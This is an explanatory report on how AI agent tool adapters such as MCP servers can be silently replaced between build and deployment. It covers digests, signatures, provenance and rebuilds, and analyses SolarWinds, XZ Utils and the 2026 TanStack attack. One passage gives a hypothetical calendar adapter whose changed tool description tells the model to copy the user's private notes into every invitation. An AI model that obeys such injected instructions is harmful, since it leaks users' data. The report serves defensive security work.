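# Silent Replacement of Agent Plugins and Tool Adapters Between Build and Deployment

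## How a tool adapter travels from source code to a running agent

A tool adapter is a program that lets an AI agent use an outside service or resource, such as a mailbox, file store, database or calendar. An AI agent is an application built around a language model. The model chooses actions but only produces text, so the application carries them out. When an agent books a meeting, for example, an adapter takes a structured request, contacts the calendar service with the user's credentials and returns the result. Plugins and extensions are familiar kinds of tool adapter.

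Developers write an adapter's source code, and a build service turns it into an artifact, the file that people distribute and run, such as a package, an extension or a container image. A registry, such as npm for JavaScript or PyPI for Python, stores the artifact and serves it under a name and a version number. The user approves the name, often only once, and gives the adapter access to an account. If the content behind that name changes along the way, the agent will normally keep calling the adapter with the same access.

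### Starting, listing and calling

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is the open standard agents use to find and call tools, and an MCP server is an adapter that implements it. Anthropic introduced the protocol in November 2024, and *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) calls it the de facto standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. Its main software libraries are downloaded close to half a billion times a month, according to the July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), though download counts include automated builds and are a poor guide to the number of users.

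Model Context Protocol's *Architecture overview* distinguishes three participants: the host, the server and the client. The host is the AI application, such as Claude Desktop or the code editor Visual Studio Code. The server is the adapter, and a component inside the host, called a client, handles the connection to each server. A server that reads local files usually runs on the user's own computer, but servers can also run remotely. The company Sentry, for example, runs its official server on its own platform.

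The host begins an exchange by starting a local adapter or contacting a remote one, and the transport rules of the Model Context Protocol (2026) define a standard method for each. The client launches a local adapter as a subprocess and trades messages with it over its input and output streams. For a remote adapter, the client sends web requests to a single address.

The client then requests a list of tools, and the adapter returns their definitions. A tool definition consists of the name, description and parameter list that the model uses to decide when and how to call the tool. The current specification, Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), also allows a display title, icons, an output schema and annotations about the tool's behavior. It requires clients to treat those annotations as untrusted unless the server is trusted. The host combines the definitions from all its adapters into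 one catalog for the model. When the model selects a tool, the client sends the tool's name and arguments to the adapter, which carries out the call and returns a result.

The July 2026 version of MCP dropped the opening handshake and continuing session that older accounts describe, so each request is now self-contained and any running copy of a remote server can answer it.

Nothing in this exchange ties the adapter to the version that the user approved. The specification lets the list of tools change. A server that supports change notices "should" send one to subscribed clients, which is weaker than "must" in technical standards. The notice also comes from the program that may have changed. In the specification's examples, a call carries the tool's name, its arguments and some details about the client, but no version or fingerprint of the definition that was current when the user agreed.

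### The path of a calendar adapter

Suppose a small team writes an adapter for an office calendar with two tools, one that lists events and one that creates them. A user installs version 1.4 in a desktop assistant, reads the two tool descriptions and approves them.

The adapter starts as source code in a repository, where the team records each change as a commit. At this stage, the team and the company that hosts the repository hold the adapter. An intruder with a stolen account or a contributor whose work gets too little review could alter the code. Every later step would then carry the alteration forward, even if it worked as intended. SLSA's *Supply chain threats* uses the term source integrity to mean that the source reflects the producer's intent, has passed through the expected processes, and has not been modified since its acceptance. SLSA is a specification that grades how far a build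 and its provenance can be trusted. Its early versions concentrated on the build, and version 1.0 did not address unauthorized changes to the source. A later draft added a separate track for them.

The build machine next downloads the adapter's dependencies from a registry. These are libraries that other people maintain, for tasks such as handling time zones and web requests, along with the further libraries they rely on. If someone has replaced one of these libraries, the replacement can enter the artifact without any change to the team's repository. If the project accepts any recent version of a library, two builds of the same commit on successive days can produce different programs.

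The build usually runs on a rented machine that the adapter's developers never see. Anyone who controls that machine could use malicious software to swap a source file just before compilation and restore it afterwards, or to alter the finished package, and the repository would still look clean. SLSA calls the relevant property build integrity, which means that the package is built from the correct, unmodified sources and dependencies, following the producer's own recipe. SLSA's *Threats & mitigations*, now at version 1.2, groups attacks by where in this pipeline they occur, because a defense at one point may not work at the next.

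Publishing uploads the artifact to the registry. The registry checks that the uploader has the right to publish under the package name, but it does not usually check that the file came from the team's build. A thief with the team's publishing password could therefore skip the build, prepare a version 1.4.1 on a laptop and upload it. Trusted publishing reduces this risk by replacing the stored password or key, which someone could steal, with a short-lived identity token issued to a build workflow.

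A listing in a registry is also weaker evidence than many users may assume. *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (Errico, Ngiam and Sojan, 2025) reports that the MCP project's own registry requires publishers to prove ownership of a code repository or web domain, but does not require a code review, security audit or malware scan. Finding the calendar adapter there therefore gives a user some evidence of who listed it, but not of what it contains.

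Before the adapter reaches the user, it sits in the registry and in any mirror or company cache that keeps a copy. A corrupted mirror could serve a different file. The adapter can also change in a more ordinary way, when the user asks for the calendar adapter without naming a version and the registry supplies whichever release its publisher has marked as the latest. In *Systematization of Knowledge*, a survey of MCP security, Gaire, Gyawali and colleagues (2025) count tampered installers and rogue updates among the main supply-chain dangers because either can silently alter a tool's functions or metadata.

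At launch, a local adapter is stored on the user's machine, where any program with permission to write to its folder could change it. The file on disk may also be only part of the code that runs. Shen and colleagues describe a server that loads its core code from an external content-delivery network at startup. After a security team has approved the server, an attacker replaces the files on that network, leaving the installed package unchanged. With a remote adapter, the user has only a web address, and the operator decides what program runs there.

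The text of the tool definitions reaches the agent last. The running adapter generates this text and can later generate a different version. On the day of approval, the description of the event-creating tool might describe it as adding a meeting with a title, a time and a list of guests. A later version might include another sentence directing the model to add the user's private notes to every invitation. The tool's name and parameters would be the same, so a user who saw only the name in a menu would have no reason to check the description again.

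### Substitution in the strict and the wider sense

Substitution means running different content under the name of an adapter that someone built, reviewed or approved, without telling the user. This excludes announced updates and adapters that were harmful from their first release. It also excludes misleading names. Errico and colleagues found two unofficial packages for the office messaging service Slack on PyPI at a time when Slack had no official MCP server. A user who installed one by mistake would have chosen the wrong adapter, but nothing would have been replaced.

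In the strict sense, the replacement happens between build and release, so the published artifact differs from what the project's reviewed source should have produced. The compromises of SolarWinds, a maker of network-management software, and XZ Utils, a set of compression tools common on Linux, are strict cases. Neither involved AI agents, but both show the mechanism unusually clearly. The malicious TanStack packages of May 2026 are also strict cases, as are the 2026 releases of Cline and MemOS that bypassed the build workflow.

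The wider sense covers everything that can happen to an adapter after a proper release. In the postmark-mcp case of 2025, an update replaced a copied email adapter. At Smithery, a service that builds and runs adapters for others, the danger in 2025 lay with the host. In the Deadbugz case of 2026, the tool descriptions changed after installation. LiteLLM, a library for calling many different language models, is a borderline case because a bad release entered the registry in March 2026 but could harm a user only if an installer picked up that version. A 2026 experiment with signed adapters that leak data examined what protection remains when the signed program is itself the problem.

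The distinction determines what an investigator can compare. In a strict case, the artifact does not match the source code. When the rightful publisher of an adapter issues a harmful update, the source, build and signature may all match. The only discrepancy is then with the earlier version that the user accepted, and an investigator can see it only if somebody kept a record of that version.

Published lists of threats classify silent replacement differently. *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025), a risk list from the software-security nonprofit OWASP, puts it under a single heading, Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities (ASI04). Shen and colleagues spread it over several of their 38 threat categories, including supply chain compromise (MCP-26), missing integrity verification (MCP-27) and the "rug pull" (MCP-16), in which a server silently changes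 after deployment.

### What each control can establish

A digest is a short value computed from a file's bytes that in practice changes if any byte changes, so a user can compare digests to check whether two files are the same. SHA-256, the most common method, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Suppose the team publishes version 1.4 of the calendar adapter with a made-up eight-character digest, 7c1e09ab. A user downloads the package, runs the same computation and gets 7c1e09ab. The match proves that the user has the same bytes the team used to compute its digest. If a corrupted mirror had changed one letter of a web address in the file, the user would have gotten an unrelated value, such as d2460f3e, and known to stop.

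The match proves nothing about whether those bytes are safe or where they came from. If an intruder had altered the package on the build machine, before the team computed anything, the team would have published d2460f3e as the official value and every user would have found a perfect match. The source of the reference value matters as well. When the same website serves both the file and its digest, an attacker who can replace one can probably replace the other. (Real digests are long for a reason. Eight characters of this kind allow about 4.3 billion values, few enough for an attacker to try trivial variations of a bad file until one of them happened to match. With 256 bits that search is hopeless.)

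A signature is cryptographic proof that the holder of a given key or identity approved exact bytes. The team signs the digest of version 1.4 with a secret key, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the result. This fixes one weakness of a bare digest, because an attacker who takes over the website still cannot produce the team's signature. However, the signature establishes only who approved the bytes. Someone who steals the key can approve anything, and an automated system that signs whatever the build produces will also sign a tampered build.

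A provenance attestation is a signed record of which build system made an artifact, from which source and by which workflow. For the calendar adapter, it might state that a particular hosted builder made the package with digest 7c1e09ab from a particular commit in the team's repository. SLSA grades how trustworthy such a record is. Build L2 requires authenticated provenance from a hosted builder, and Build L3 adds isolation between builds. The record helps only if someone compares it with the provenance the package should have, which is SLSA's remedy for packages built from modified source. An attestation for a build from an unofficial copy of the repository can be authentic, and a program that checks only for a valid attestation will accept it.

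A build is reproducible if the same source, built in the same specified environment, always yields identical bytes. This lets an outsider test whether the source produces the artifact without having to trust the builder. For example, a second party can build version 1.4 on an independent machine and compare digests. If the official package has the digest d2460f3e and the independent one has 7c1e09ab, either something happened in the official build or the two environments differed. Matching digests show that the builder added nothing of its own. They do not show that the source is safe, and a malicious library that both parties downloaded will appear in both results.

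Pinning means fixing the exact version or digest that an installer may use, and a lockfile records these choices for a whole set of packages. A user who has pinned the calendar adapter to 1.4 will not automatically receive 1.4.1. Of the five controls, only pinning is based on the user's own past decision, which makes it the natural defense against a harmful update. Pinning the digest also removes the need to trust the registry to serve the same file under the same version number. Both kinds of pin block good updates, including security fixes, and a pin set after the replacement preserves the wrong adapter.

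### What agent deployments add

All of these controls come from ordinary software distribution and are based on the assumption that somebody can inspect a file before it runs and that the file won't change afterward. This assumption holds less well in agent deployments because hosts fetch adapters at launch, operators run adapters remotely, and tool descriptions act as instructions to the model.

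Fetching an adapter at launch removes the point at which someone would check it. *MCP architecture explained*, a tutorial, includes a sample configuration that starts a local file adapter through npx, which can download and run an npm package in one step. The configuration names the package but not a version. One tutorial is weak evidence of general practice, but Shen and colleagues also list clients that always take the latest version among the common failures. Each launch can then be a new installation. The person connecting the systems is often not an engineer. According to Errico and colleagues, connecting two systems used to require someone to read the specification and review its security properties, but MCP lets end users make the connection themselves.

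Most of the controls do not apply to a remote adapter. A user cannot compute the digest of a program that runs on another company's machines, and the operator decides which code a pinned version number refers to. The encrypted connection identifies the web domain at the other end, but not the code running there. During an ordinary upgrade, two consecutive calls could reach different versions, because any running copy of the server may answer any request. A remote adapter does not run code on the user's computer, while a local one usually runs with the user's own permissions. The damage from a replaced remote adapter should therefore be limited to the data and credentials that pass through it, though this may still be serious if the adapter handles a mailbox or a company database. Gaire and colleagues relay a warning that people discussing MCP confuse local programs with remote servers, and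 so misjudge what each can access.

Tool descriptions are prose, but they also steer the agent. Shen and colleagues stress that the protocol does not validate this text and that it is invisible to most monitoring systems. The model also reads any descriptions nested in the parameter list. Anyone who can edit any of these fields can influence what the agent does without changing executable code. The protocol's own overview lets applications decide how to use the model and the material they collect, and it recommends that hosts with many servers load tools progressively. Shen and colleagues therefore overstate the specification when they write that it requires a host to present every available tool to the model. A careful host could filter or withhold a changed description, provided it detected the change.

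The usual safeguard, asking the user to approve a tool call, offers limited help. The specification recommends that a human always be able to refuse a call and that the client show the inputs before sending them. For the calendar adapter, the prompt would show a title, a time and some guests, but nothing about the program that will handle them. An altered adapter can create the meeting as approved and also send a copy of the details elsewhere.

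Shen and colleagues propose that clients store digests of the definitions a user has approved and alert the user when they change. The current specification makes this somewhat easier, perhaps by accident. It recommends that servers return their tools in a consistent order to help caching, which should also make unchanged lists simple to compare. But a server may legitimately show different tools to users with different permissions, so an administrator's recorded digest might not match an ordinary employee's list. Developers also reword descriptions for harmless reasons, and users who see frequent alerts learn to click through them, a failure that the same taxonomy lists as approval fatigue. Even a client that handled all of this well would compare only the text, so it would miss a remote calendar adapter that kept its definitions unchanged but did something different with the appointments.

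## SolarWinds and XZ Utils: comparing a release with its source

The most direct way to detect tampering between a program's source code and its release is to build the source again somewhere else and compare the two results. Two attacks on ordinary software show how much this can catch. At SolarWinds, malware changed the product while the company's server was compiling it. A maintainer of XZ Utils published release archives containing a build script that was not in the public repository.

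### SolarWinds: a source file swapped during compilation

SolarWinds makes Orion, a suite of network-management tools that many large companies and US government agencies used on their internal networks. According to the company's timeline, reported by Krebs on Security (2021), intruders first compromised its development environment on September 4, 2019, and soon began testing ways to insert code into Orion. The attack became public in December 2020.

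*SUNSPOT*, a technical report by CrowdStrike, a security firm that helped with the investigation, reconstructs the method from a SolarWinds build server. The intruders had installed malware, also called SUNSPOT, that checked every second whether the server had started compiling Orion. When it had, SUNSPOT backed up one source file and replaced it with an altered version, so the compiler built a backdoor into the product. After the compiler finished, SUNSPOT restored the original file and deleted the backup.

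Much of the malware was designed to avoid breaking the build, which would have led developers to investigate. Before replacing a source file, SUNSPOT compared the file's digest with a stored value, probably to confirm that the altered version would fit. The inserted code also suppressed compiler warnings about itself. A developer who opened the source file before or after the build would have found nothing wrong.

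SolarWinds then signed the backdoored file, so customers who checked the signature correctly confirmed that the file came from SolarWinds. A provenance attestation from the same server would probably not have revealed the backdoor either, because it would have listed the right repository and builder. Pinning would have protected customers only while they stayed on an older version.

### How a second build exposes a change

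Malware on one build server does not affect a build on a clean machine elsewhere, so comparing the two builds can reveal tampering. But two untampered builds of the same source often differ too, so the people comparing them must first remove the harmless causes of difference.

For version 1.4 of the calendar adapter, they would first pin the source to an exact commit, because a project can later move a label such as "v1.4" to a different one. They would then pin the dependencies with a lockfile. They would also need to pin the build tools. *Reproducibility is Not Enough* (Solarin, Kalu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Python package called tidesurf, whose developers had used version 3.2.3 of Cython, a tool that translates Python into C. The rebuild used version 3.2.6 and generated different C files from the same source.

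The environment comes last and includes the operating system, folder paths, language settings and clock. Matthew Suozzo, who started Google's OSS Rebuild project, explained in a 2026 talk on build auditing that language settings can change the order in which a build combines files, and that some builds adapt to the number of processor cores.

Two parties then build the adapter on independent machines and compare digests. If the digests differ, they unpack both artifacts and look for the files that differ, often with diffoscope, a tool that opens nested archives and lists the differences.

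Suppose the team built its package at 10:02 on March 3, 2026, and got the digest 7c1e09ab, while an outsider built the same commit two days later and got e58b20f1. (These digests are again made up and shortened.) Every file has the same contents in both packages, but the archive format also stores a modification time for each file. The build set that to the time it ran, so the digests differ.

The team can prevent this in later releases by setting SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a variable that many build tools read in place of the clock. It holds a number of seconds since the start of 1970, commonly the time of the commit. For a commit made at noon UTC on March 2, both parties would set it to 1772452800. Their archives would then contain identical times no matter when they ran the build.

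For a package that is already public, the outsider can instead normalize the two files by copying each package, setting every stored time in both copies to the same value, and computing the digests again. If both copies now give 40aa9d17, the timestamps were the only difference. The check no longer covers anything the outsider erases before comparing. Erasing file times is nearly harmless, but erasing a field that can start a program during installation would not be.

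At SolarWinds, the same procedure would have produced a mismatch that no adjustment of timestamps or paths could remove, because the official Orion file contained code that a clean build would have lacked. Investigating the mismatch would have been feasible, since CrowdStrike decompiled a backdoored Orion file and recovered code very close to what the intruders had inserted. If ordinary Orion builds also differed from one another for harmless reasons, engineers would have had to work through those differences first.

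Orion is proprietary, so only SolarWinds, or someone it trusted with the source code, could have rebuilt it on a second machine and compared the result with the release. That machine would also have had to be out of the intruders' reach. A repeat build on the infected server would have triggered SUNSPOT again, and the two backdoored builds might well have matched.

### XZ Utils: a build script outside the repository

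XZ Utils is open source, so anyone could have rebuilt it. A contributor using the name Jia Tan, presumably a pseudonym, began sending useful improvements in 2021 and apparently had permission to change the repository by December 2022 (Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues, *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, 2024). In February 2024, Jia Tan released version 5.6.0 with a backdoor in two parts.

The malicious code itself was in the public repository, in two compressed files that Jia Tan had added as test data and that did nothing on their own. A reader would have seen only noise, and a compression project has good reason to store damaged archives for testing. In *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, the message that disclosed the attack, Freund (2024) pointed out that no test in version 5.6.0 used these files.

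An altered build script activated the code hidden in the test files. This script was only in the release archives that the project uploaded by hand, not in those that GitHub generates directly from the repository. When a Linux distribution built its package from an uploaded archive, the script extracted the hidden code and linked it into liblzma, the project's compression library. Debian and several other distributions modify OpenSSH, the standard remote-login program, in a way that loads this library indirectly. On those systems, anyone with a particular private key could run commands on the server without logging in.

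Freund found the backdoor by noticing that remote logins on a development version of Debian were using too much processor time, not by comparing builds. He measured a failed login at about 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3.

An independent rebuild would have exposed the backdoor only if it started from the repository instead of the uploaded archive. Rebuilding from the archive with Debian's build process would have reproduced the backdoor exactly, and Suozzo described the compromised Debian package in his talk as fully reproducible. A rebuild from the repository would have produced a clean library, because nothing there extracted the code from the test files. That library would have differed from the one distributions were shipping, and investigating the difference would have led to the script.

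Comparing the uploaded archive with the repository would have been simpler and would have revealed the script without any compiling, but it would also have listed many harmless files. Projects that use Autoconf, a common system for generating build scripts, normally include generated files in their release archives that are not in the repository. According to *Build Code is Still Code* (2026), the attackers exploited this generation step instead of directly changing the Makefiles, which control compilation. To find the malicious script, a reviewer would have had to trace each extra file to its origin. That would have worked here because the script was a modified copy of a standard one, and Freund found that the malicious line was not in the standard version.

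The script also checked its environment, and acted only on 64-bit Intel-type Linux systems with a particular compiler and linker, during a Debian or RPM package build. Freund thought the package-build condition was probably meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. A rebuilder who compiled the same bad archive outside a package build would have gotten a clean library, and its difference from the official one might have exposed the attack. Following the usual advice to copy the official environment as faithfully as possible would have hidden the attack, because both libraries would have contained the backdoor.

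If Jia Tan had committed the script to the repository as well, a Debian package built from the repository would also have contained the backdoor, and independent builders who followed Debian's process would have gotten the same digest. Rebuilding tests whether an artifact follows from its source, so it doesn't detect malicious content already in the source. But committing the script would have let reviewers read it. Lins and colleagues report that Jia Tan added the script to the list of files that the repository ignores, which kept it out of view.

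The uploaded archives came with signature files, but a valid signature gave no protection because the uploader was a real maintainer of the project. Provenance checks could have helped more than at SolarWinds. A distribution that accepted only archives from an automated build of the public repository would have refused these, although a maintainer with Jia Tan's access might have been able to alter the automated build instead. Staying on an older version helped most. When Freund disclosed the attack, few distributions had adopted the affected releases, mostly in pre-release versions of their own.

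Since then, some developers have looked for ways to detect an attack that reproduces perfectly. Suozzo's team now records what a build does as well as what it produces. In the XZ case, the build started reading test files although Debian had switched the tests off, and a simple text utility wrote a compiled object file, which a compiler would normally write. *Build Code is Still Code* goes further and proposes a sandbox that isolates the phases of a build from one another, which would have kept the backdoor out of the library. Both ideas look convincing against a known attack, and Suozzo conceded the benefit of hindsight, but an attacker who knew the rules would try to stay within them.

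### How many packages outsiders can rebuild

Rebuilding works well where one system records everything that goes into a build. Nix, a package manager for Linux and other systems, does this. In *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?*, Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann (2025) used Nix to rebuild historical packages, with a dataset of more than 709,000 package builds. Between 69 and 91 percent were bit-for-bit identical, depending on the date within 2017–2023. They attribute about 15 percent of the failures to embedded build dates.

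On npm and PyPI, maintainers build packages wherever they like and upload the finished file. The registry has no full record of the build, so an outsider has to work out which commit, tools and commands the maintainer used. Google's OSS Rebuild tries to do this for the public. *Introducing OSS Rebuild* (Suozzo, 2025) describes how the service infers build instructions, rebuilds the package, and compares the result with the published package after normalizing both. If they match, it publishes a signed provenance record with the instructions. The maintainer does not have to take part.

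An independent rebuilder of this kind does not share the original project's build machines or caches. SLSA makes this point about the poisoned TanStack packages of May 2026. A clean rebuild would not have matched those packages, if the builds were otherwise reproducible. Rebuilders can also offer their own copies for download, which lets users avoid the original pipeline.

Suozzo wrote in 2025 that automation already gave most packages this protection without effort from users or maintainers. Two studies from 2026 are less favorable. In *No Snake Oil* (2026), Dietrich and White tested OSS Rebuild and Macaron, a similar tool from Oracle, on popular Python releases that contain no compiled code. They report each result as a share of the releases that reached that stage, but the table below gives every result as a share of all 10,449 releases.

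| Result | Macaron | OSS Rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuild produced a package | 7,106 (68.0%) | 5,908 (56.5%) |
| Package identical to the one on PyPI, byte for byte | 1,092 (10.5%) | 1,131 (10.8%) |
| Same Python source, and package equivalent after normalizing | 3,588 (34.3%) | 4,374 (41.9%) |

The last row depends on a tool that Dietrich and White wrote to ignore differences that do not affect how a package behaves, such as the name of the build tool in a metadata file. They reviewed the tool's rules carefully but did not formally prove them correct. Without such a tool, a security team that treated every mismatch as suspicious would have to investigate roughly four out of five completed rebuilds. Dietrich and White expect that engineers would soon start to ignore the alerts.

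Many of the failures happened before there was anything to compare. Macaron most often failed because it could not identify the source repository. OSS Rebuild could not rebuild version 1.83.13 of the language-model library LiteLLM because it did not support the project's build tool, and Macaron failed on a later test release of LiteLLM because it could not obtain a required build dependency. These attempts did not independently confirm either release, but neither failure is a sign of tampering.

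Solarin and colleagues studied a broader sample of 34,005 packages from four registries, using the latest release of each as of May 2026 and allowing no human help. Among npm packages without provenance, they rebuilt and compared 50.9 percent, and 52.9 percent of those matched, or about 27 percent of the packages they tried. For the same group on PyPI, the figures were 49.1 and 64.6 percent, or about 32 percent overall. They counted packages as matching even if they differed in archive details or in certain files and fields that do not run.

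Solarin and colleagues call these rates lower bounds, because a better tool might succeed where theirs failed. But the rates could also be too high, because they leave out packages with no link to a public repository, which an outsider cannot rebuild. Such packages made up between 14.7 and 42.4 percent of the total, depending on the registry.

Packages with provenance did much better, reaching about 53 percent on npm, but little of the improvement came from the attestations themselves. Solarin and colleagues rebuilt the same packages with and without the recorded provenance and found that using it added only 1.5 percentage points on npm and 3.6 on PyPI. Projects that adopt provenance seem to have tidier builds in general. The record can also point to the wrong commit. For version 1.5.2 of the Python library freezegun, Dietrich and White found that the attestation named the commit that had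 started the release process, not the later one that updated the version number. Macaron used that commit and built version 1.5.1.

Solarin and colleagues also compared their own pipeline with OSS Rebuild on 600 widely used packages from npm, PyPI and Crates.io, the registry for the Rust language. OSS Rebuild verified 158 and their pipeline verified 331. Even among packages it already supported, OSS Rebuild verified only 46 of 100 on npm and 26 of 100 on PyPI. They tested one version of OSS Rebuild and may have missed settings that would have helped it, so the comparison is less reliable than the finding that both tools often fail.

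At these rates, a match is strong evidence that nobody altered a package after the source left the repository. Suozzo's announcement lists unsubmitted source code among the problems that OSS Rebuild can detect, because the service will not attest to a package that contains it. But the service also fails to attest to many ordinary packages, so a failed rebuild is almost no evidence of an attack.

### Bundled JavaScript, Python wheels and container images

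No one appears to have published a measurement of how many MCP servers an outsider can rebuild. The general figures for npm and PyPI are the nearest guide, since *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (2025) reports that most developers of servers in JavaScript or TypeScript publish them on npm. These figures are only a rough guide because MCP servers may use newer build tools than the average package, or their developers may take less care over releases.

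Many JavaScript adapters ship as a bundle, in which a build tool has merged the adapter and its libraries into a few files. Solarin and colleagues found that rebuilds of bundled or translated npm packages matched the published versions more often than rebuilds of packages that npm had simply packed up. The result depended on whether the packaging steps gave the same output each time. A frequent problem was a build step that outsiders could not see. For example, the release process for the package lingui-swc generated files that the standard npm command did not, so the rebuild lacked them. Adapter developers could avoid this by listing every build step in the package's own manifest and pinning the versions of their tools. When a bundle fails to match, the cause may be tedious to find, because a change in one library alters a file that also contains the others.

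Some npm packages also download more code during installation. Suozzo showed one that fetches a prebuilt program for the user's type of computer from GitHub. An attestation for the npm package does not cover that program, and the file at that address could later change. An adapter built this way could pass a rebuild check and still run downloaded code that the check did not cover.

Python adapters usually come as wheels, Python's ready-to-install package format. If a wheel contains only Python code and the project uses a modern build tool, a rebuild from source has a reasonable chance of matching the published file. Solarin and colleagues found that wheels with compiled parts matched far less often, because the result depends on the compiler and its settings. Dietrich and White left out 1,731 of their original 12,180 releases because neither of their tools builds packages with compiled parts.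 An adapter written purely in Python may still depend on compiled libraries, for example to connect to a database, and a successful rebuild of the adapter would not verify those libraries.

Neither of the 2026 studies measured container images, which package an adapter with a language runtime and parts of an operating system. To reproduce a whole image, a rebuilder has to use the same version of every component. An image that installs the latest system packages during its build may come out differently if it is rebuilt a week later. The results for Nix suggest that complete environments can be reproducible when a system records every input, but they do not show how often ordinary images are. A rebuilder can instead extract the adapter's files from the image and compare them with a fresh build, but this leaves the rest of the image unexamined.

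OSS Rebuild rebuilds packages after publication, so an agent host that fetches the newest version of an adapter at every launch may run a bad release within minutes of its appearance. The host could wait for a rebuilder to confirm each new version, but if adapters resemble other npm and PyPI packages, rebuilders would never confirm many of them.

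## TanStack, May 2026: malicious packages with valid provenance

TanStack is a family of open-source JavaScript libraries for building websites. Semgrep's *TanStack Router Packages Hit by Mini Shai-Hulud TheBeautifulSandsOfTime Supply Chain Attack* lists data fetching, page rendering and routing (deciding which page to show for a web address) among their uses. The libraries are not tool adapters, and an adapter would include them only as dependencies, for example to build a settings page that opens in the browser.

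On May 11, 2026, an attacker published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages on npm in about six minutes. These versions carried valid provenance attestations from the project's own release workflow.

TanStack had followed the advice of the time. According to CybelAngel's *TanStack Npm Supply-Chain Attack*, it had moved to trusted publishing so there would be no long-lived npm token to steal, and every maintainer used two-factor login. Three months before the attack, The Hacker News' *npm's Update to Harden Their Supply Chain, and Points to Consider* (2026) had called the identity tokens behind trusted publishing "very hard to compromise" and predicted that their wide use would almost eliminate attacks of this kind.

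### From a pull request to the npm registry

The main account of the attack is Linsley's *Postmortem* (2026), which TanStack published the same day. TanStack builds its releases on GitHub Actions, a service that runs jobs on rented machines in response to events in a repository. A file called a workflow lists a job's steps and the event that starts it.

The attack began with a pull request, GitHub's term for a proposed change. Anyone can copy a public repository to their own account, edit the copy and propose the result. Because the proposed code may be hostile, TanStack's ordinary test workflow required a maintainer's approval before running a newcomer's code. Another workflow, which measured how each proposal affected the size of the libraries, used a trigger that skips this approval and runs the job in the main repository's security context. That is safe for a job that only adds labels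 or comments, but this one built the proposed code, which let the attacker's program run with some of the repository's own privileges.

The developer who wrote this workflow had tried to limit the danger by giving the job read-only permissions. Those permissions did not cover the build cache, where GitHub keeps downloaded dependencies for later jobs to reuse, because GitHub saves the cache with a separate internal credential. The size check shared its cache with the release workflow, and the attacker's program put altered files there under the label that the release workflow would look up next. The label was easy to predict because it came from a digest of the project's public lockfile.

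The job saved the poisoned cache at 11:29 UTC. Two minutes later, the attacker removed all proposed changes from the pull request and closed it. No maintainer had accepted any of the attacker's code.

At 19:15, a maintainer merged an unrelated fix by another contributor, which started the release workflow. The workflow restored the cache as designed, and the altered files ran on the build machine. Trusted publishing requires the release workflow to have permission to obtain an identity token. The malware took that token from the machine's memory and used it to upload packages directly to npm. A second merge started another run a minute later, and a second malicious version of each package appeared at 19:26.

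Linsley stresses that the attack needed the unsafe trigger, the shared cache and the exposed token together. None of these weaknesses was new. The security researcher Adnan Khan had described cache poisoning on GitHub in 2024, and the malware reused a memory-reading script from an attack in March 2025. *TanStack Compromised* (Lupin & Holmes, 2026) claims that the security firm's analysis tool flagged the whole chain on April 16, 25 days before the attack. The firm made this claim after the attack and has a product to promote, but it is plausible because the workflow files were public.

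### What the attestations recorded

The attestations listed a GitHub-hosted machine as the builder, TanStack/router as the repository, and the project's release workflow on the main branch. These details were all accurate, because the attacker's code ran on that machine, in that workflow, after a genuine change to that branch.

A user who compared these details with TanStack's normal ones would therefore have accepted the packages. The comparison can expose a build from an unofficial copy of the repository, or an upload with a stolen long-lived token, which would normally lack an attestation from the release workflow. It only works if the attacker's build differs from the official one in some recorded detail, and in this case the attacker was working inside the official build.

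The signatures did not reveal the attack either. npm's attestations rely on Sigstore, a public service that lets a build workflow sign with its identity instead of a long-lived key. The attacker presented the stolen identity token to Sigstore and obtained attestations that the SLSA project describes as indistinguishable from those on legitimate packages.

The packages contained malicious code that was absent from the source named in their provenance, a mismatch that an independent rebuild could have exposed. Pinning also protected anyone whose lockfile already held an older version and who did not update that evening. The official advisory, OSV's *GHSA-g7cv-rxg3-hmpx* (2026), told users to pin every TanStack dependency to a known-good version from before 19:00 UTC.

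### Build L2 or Build L3

Several reports said the packages carried valid SLSA Build L3 attestations. The SLSA project replied that npm's built-in provenance reaches only Build L2. At that level, the platform isn't required to prevent one build from influencing another or to keep signing credentials away from build steps.

Build L3 adds those requirements, and three of its rules bear on the attack:

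- One build must not be able to put false entries into a cache that another build uses.
- A build must not be able to reach the platform's secrets, such as the key that signs provenance.
- One build must not be able to persist or influence the environment of a later build.

The SLSA project says the attack violated all three. It argues that a platform meeting Build L3 would have prevented the cache poisoning, a threat the specification names explicitly. Ideally, such a platform labels each cache with a digest of everything that went into it. TanStack's label depended only on the lockfile, so the size check and the release workflow used the same label. If the label had also covered the attacker's proposed code, the release workflow would have looked for a different label and would not have loaded the poisoned cache.

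The SLSA project's answer about which level applied is convincing, although the project has an interest in defending its specification. The level depends on how the build platform works, and a valid signature cannot show that the platform isolates its builds. Users have to find out separately which level a builder achieves. Even so, an attacker facing a stricter platform might have found another route.

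At Build L2, users have to trust every developer who can influence the build, while at Build L3 they trust the platform to resist those developers. On GitHub, projects currently reach Build L3 by calling a shared workflow instead of writing their own, so users have to trust whoever controls that workflow. The SLSA project concedes that this moves the root of trust without removing it.

The SLSA project also acknowledges limits in its specification, which does not assess whether a workflow's trigger is safe. An attacker who exploits the trigger TanStack used can also steal publishing credentials without tampering with a build. Provenance does not show whether the producer intended everything that ran. Once hostile code is inside a trusted workflow, no policy later applied to the attestation can repair the result. Build L3 also does not protect against malicious source code that a platform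 builds faithfully.

SLSA's newer Source Track records whether a commit went through the required reviews and branch protections. It probably would not have helped here, because the commits that started the two release runs were genuine.

### Two failed runs that published packages

The malware broke TanStack's tests, and both runs of the release workflow failed. The workflow publishes only after the tests pass, so it skipped its publishing step, but the malicious packages still appeared on npm.

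According to the SLSA project, an alert for packages published during failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. The standard tools for checking provenance do not look at how a run ended. A check at the moment of upload would have found the run still in progress. Linsley records the first uploads at 19:20:39 and the end of that run at 19:20:47. For the second run, the times are 19:26:14 and 19:26:20. A program that waited a minute before installing could have detected the failure.

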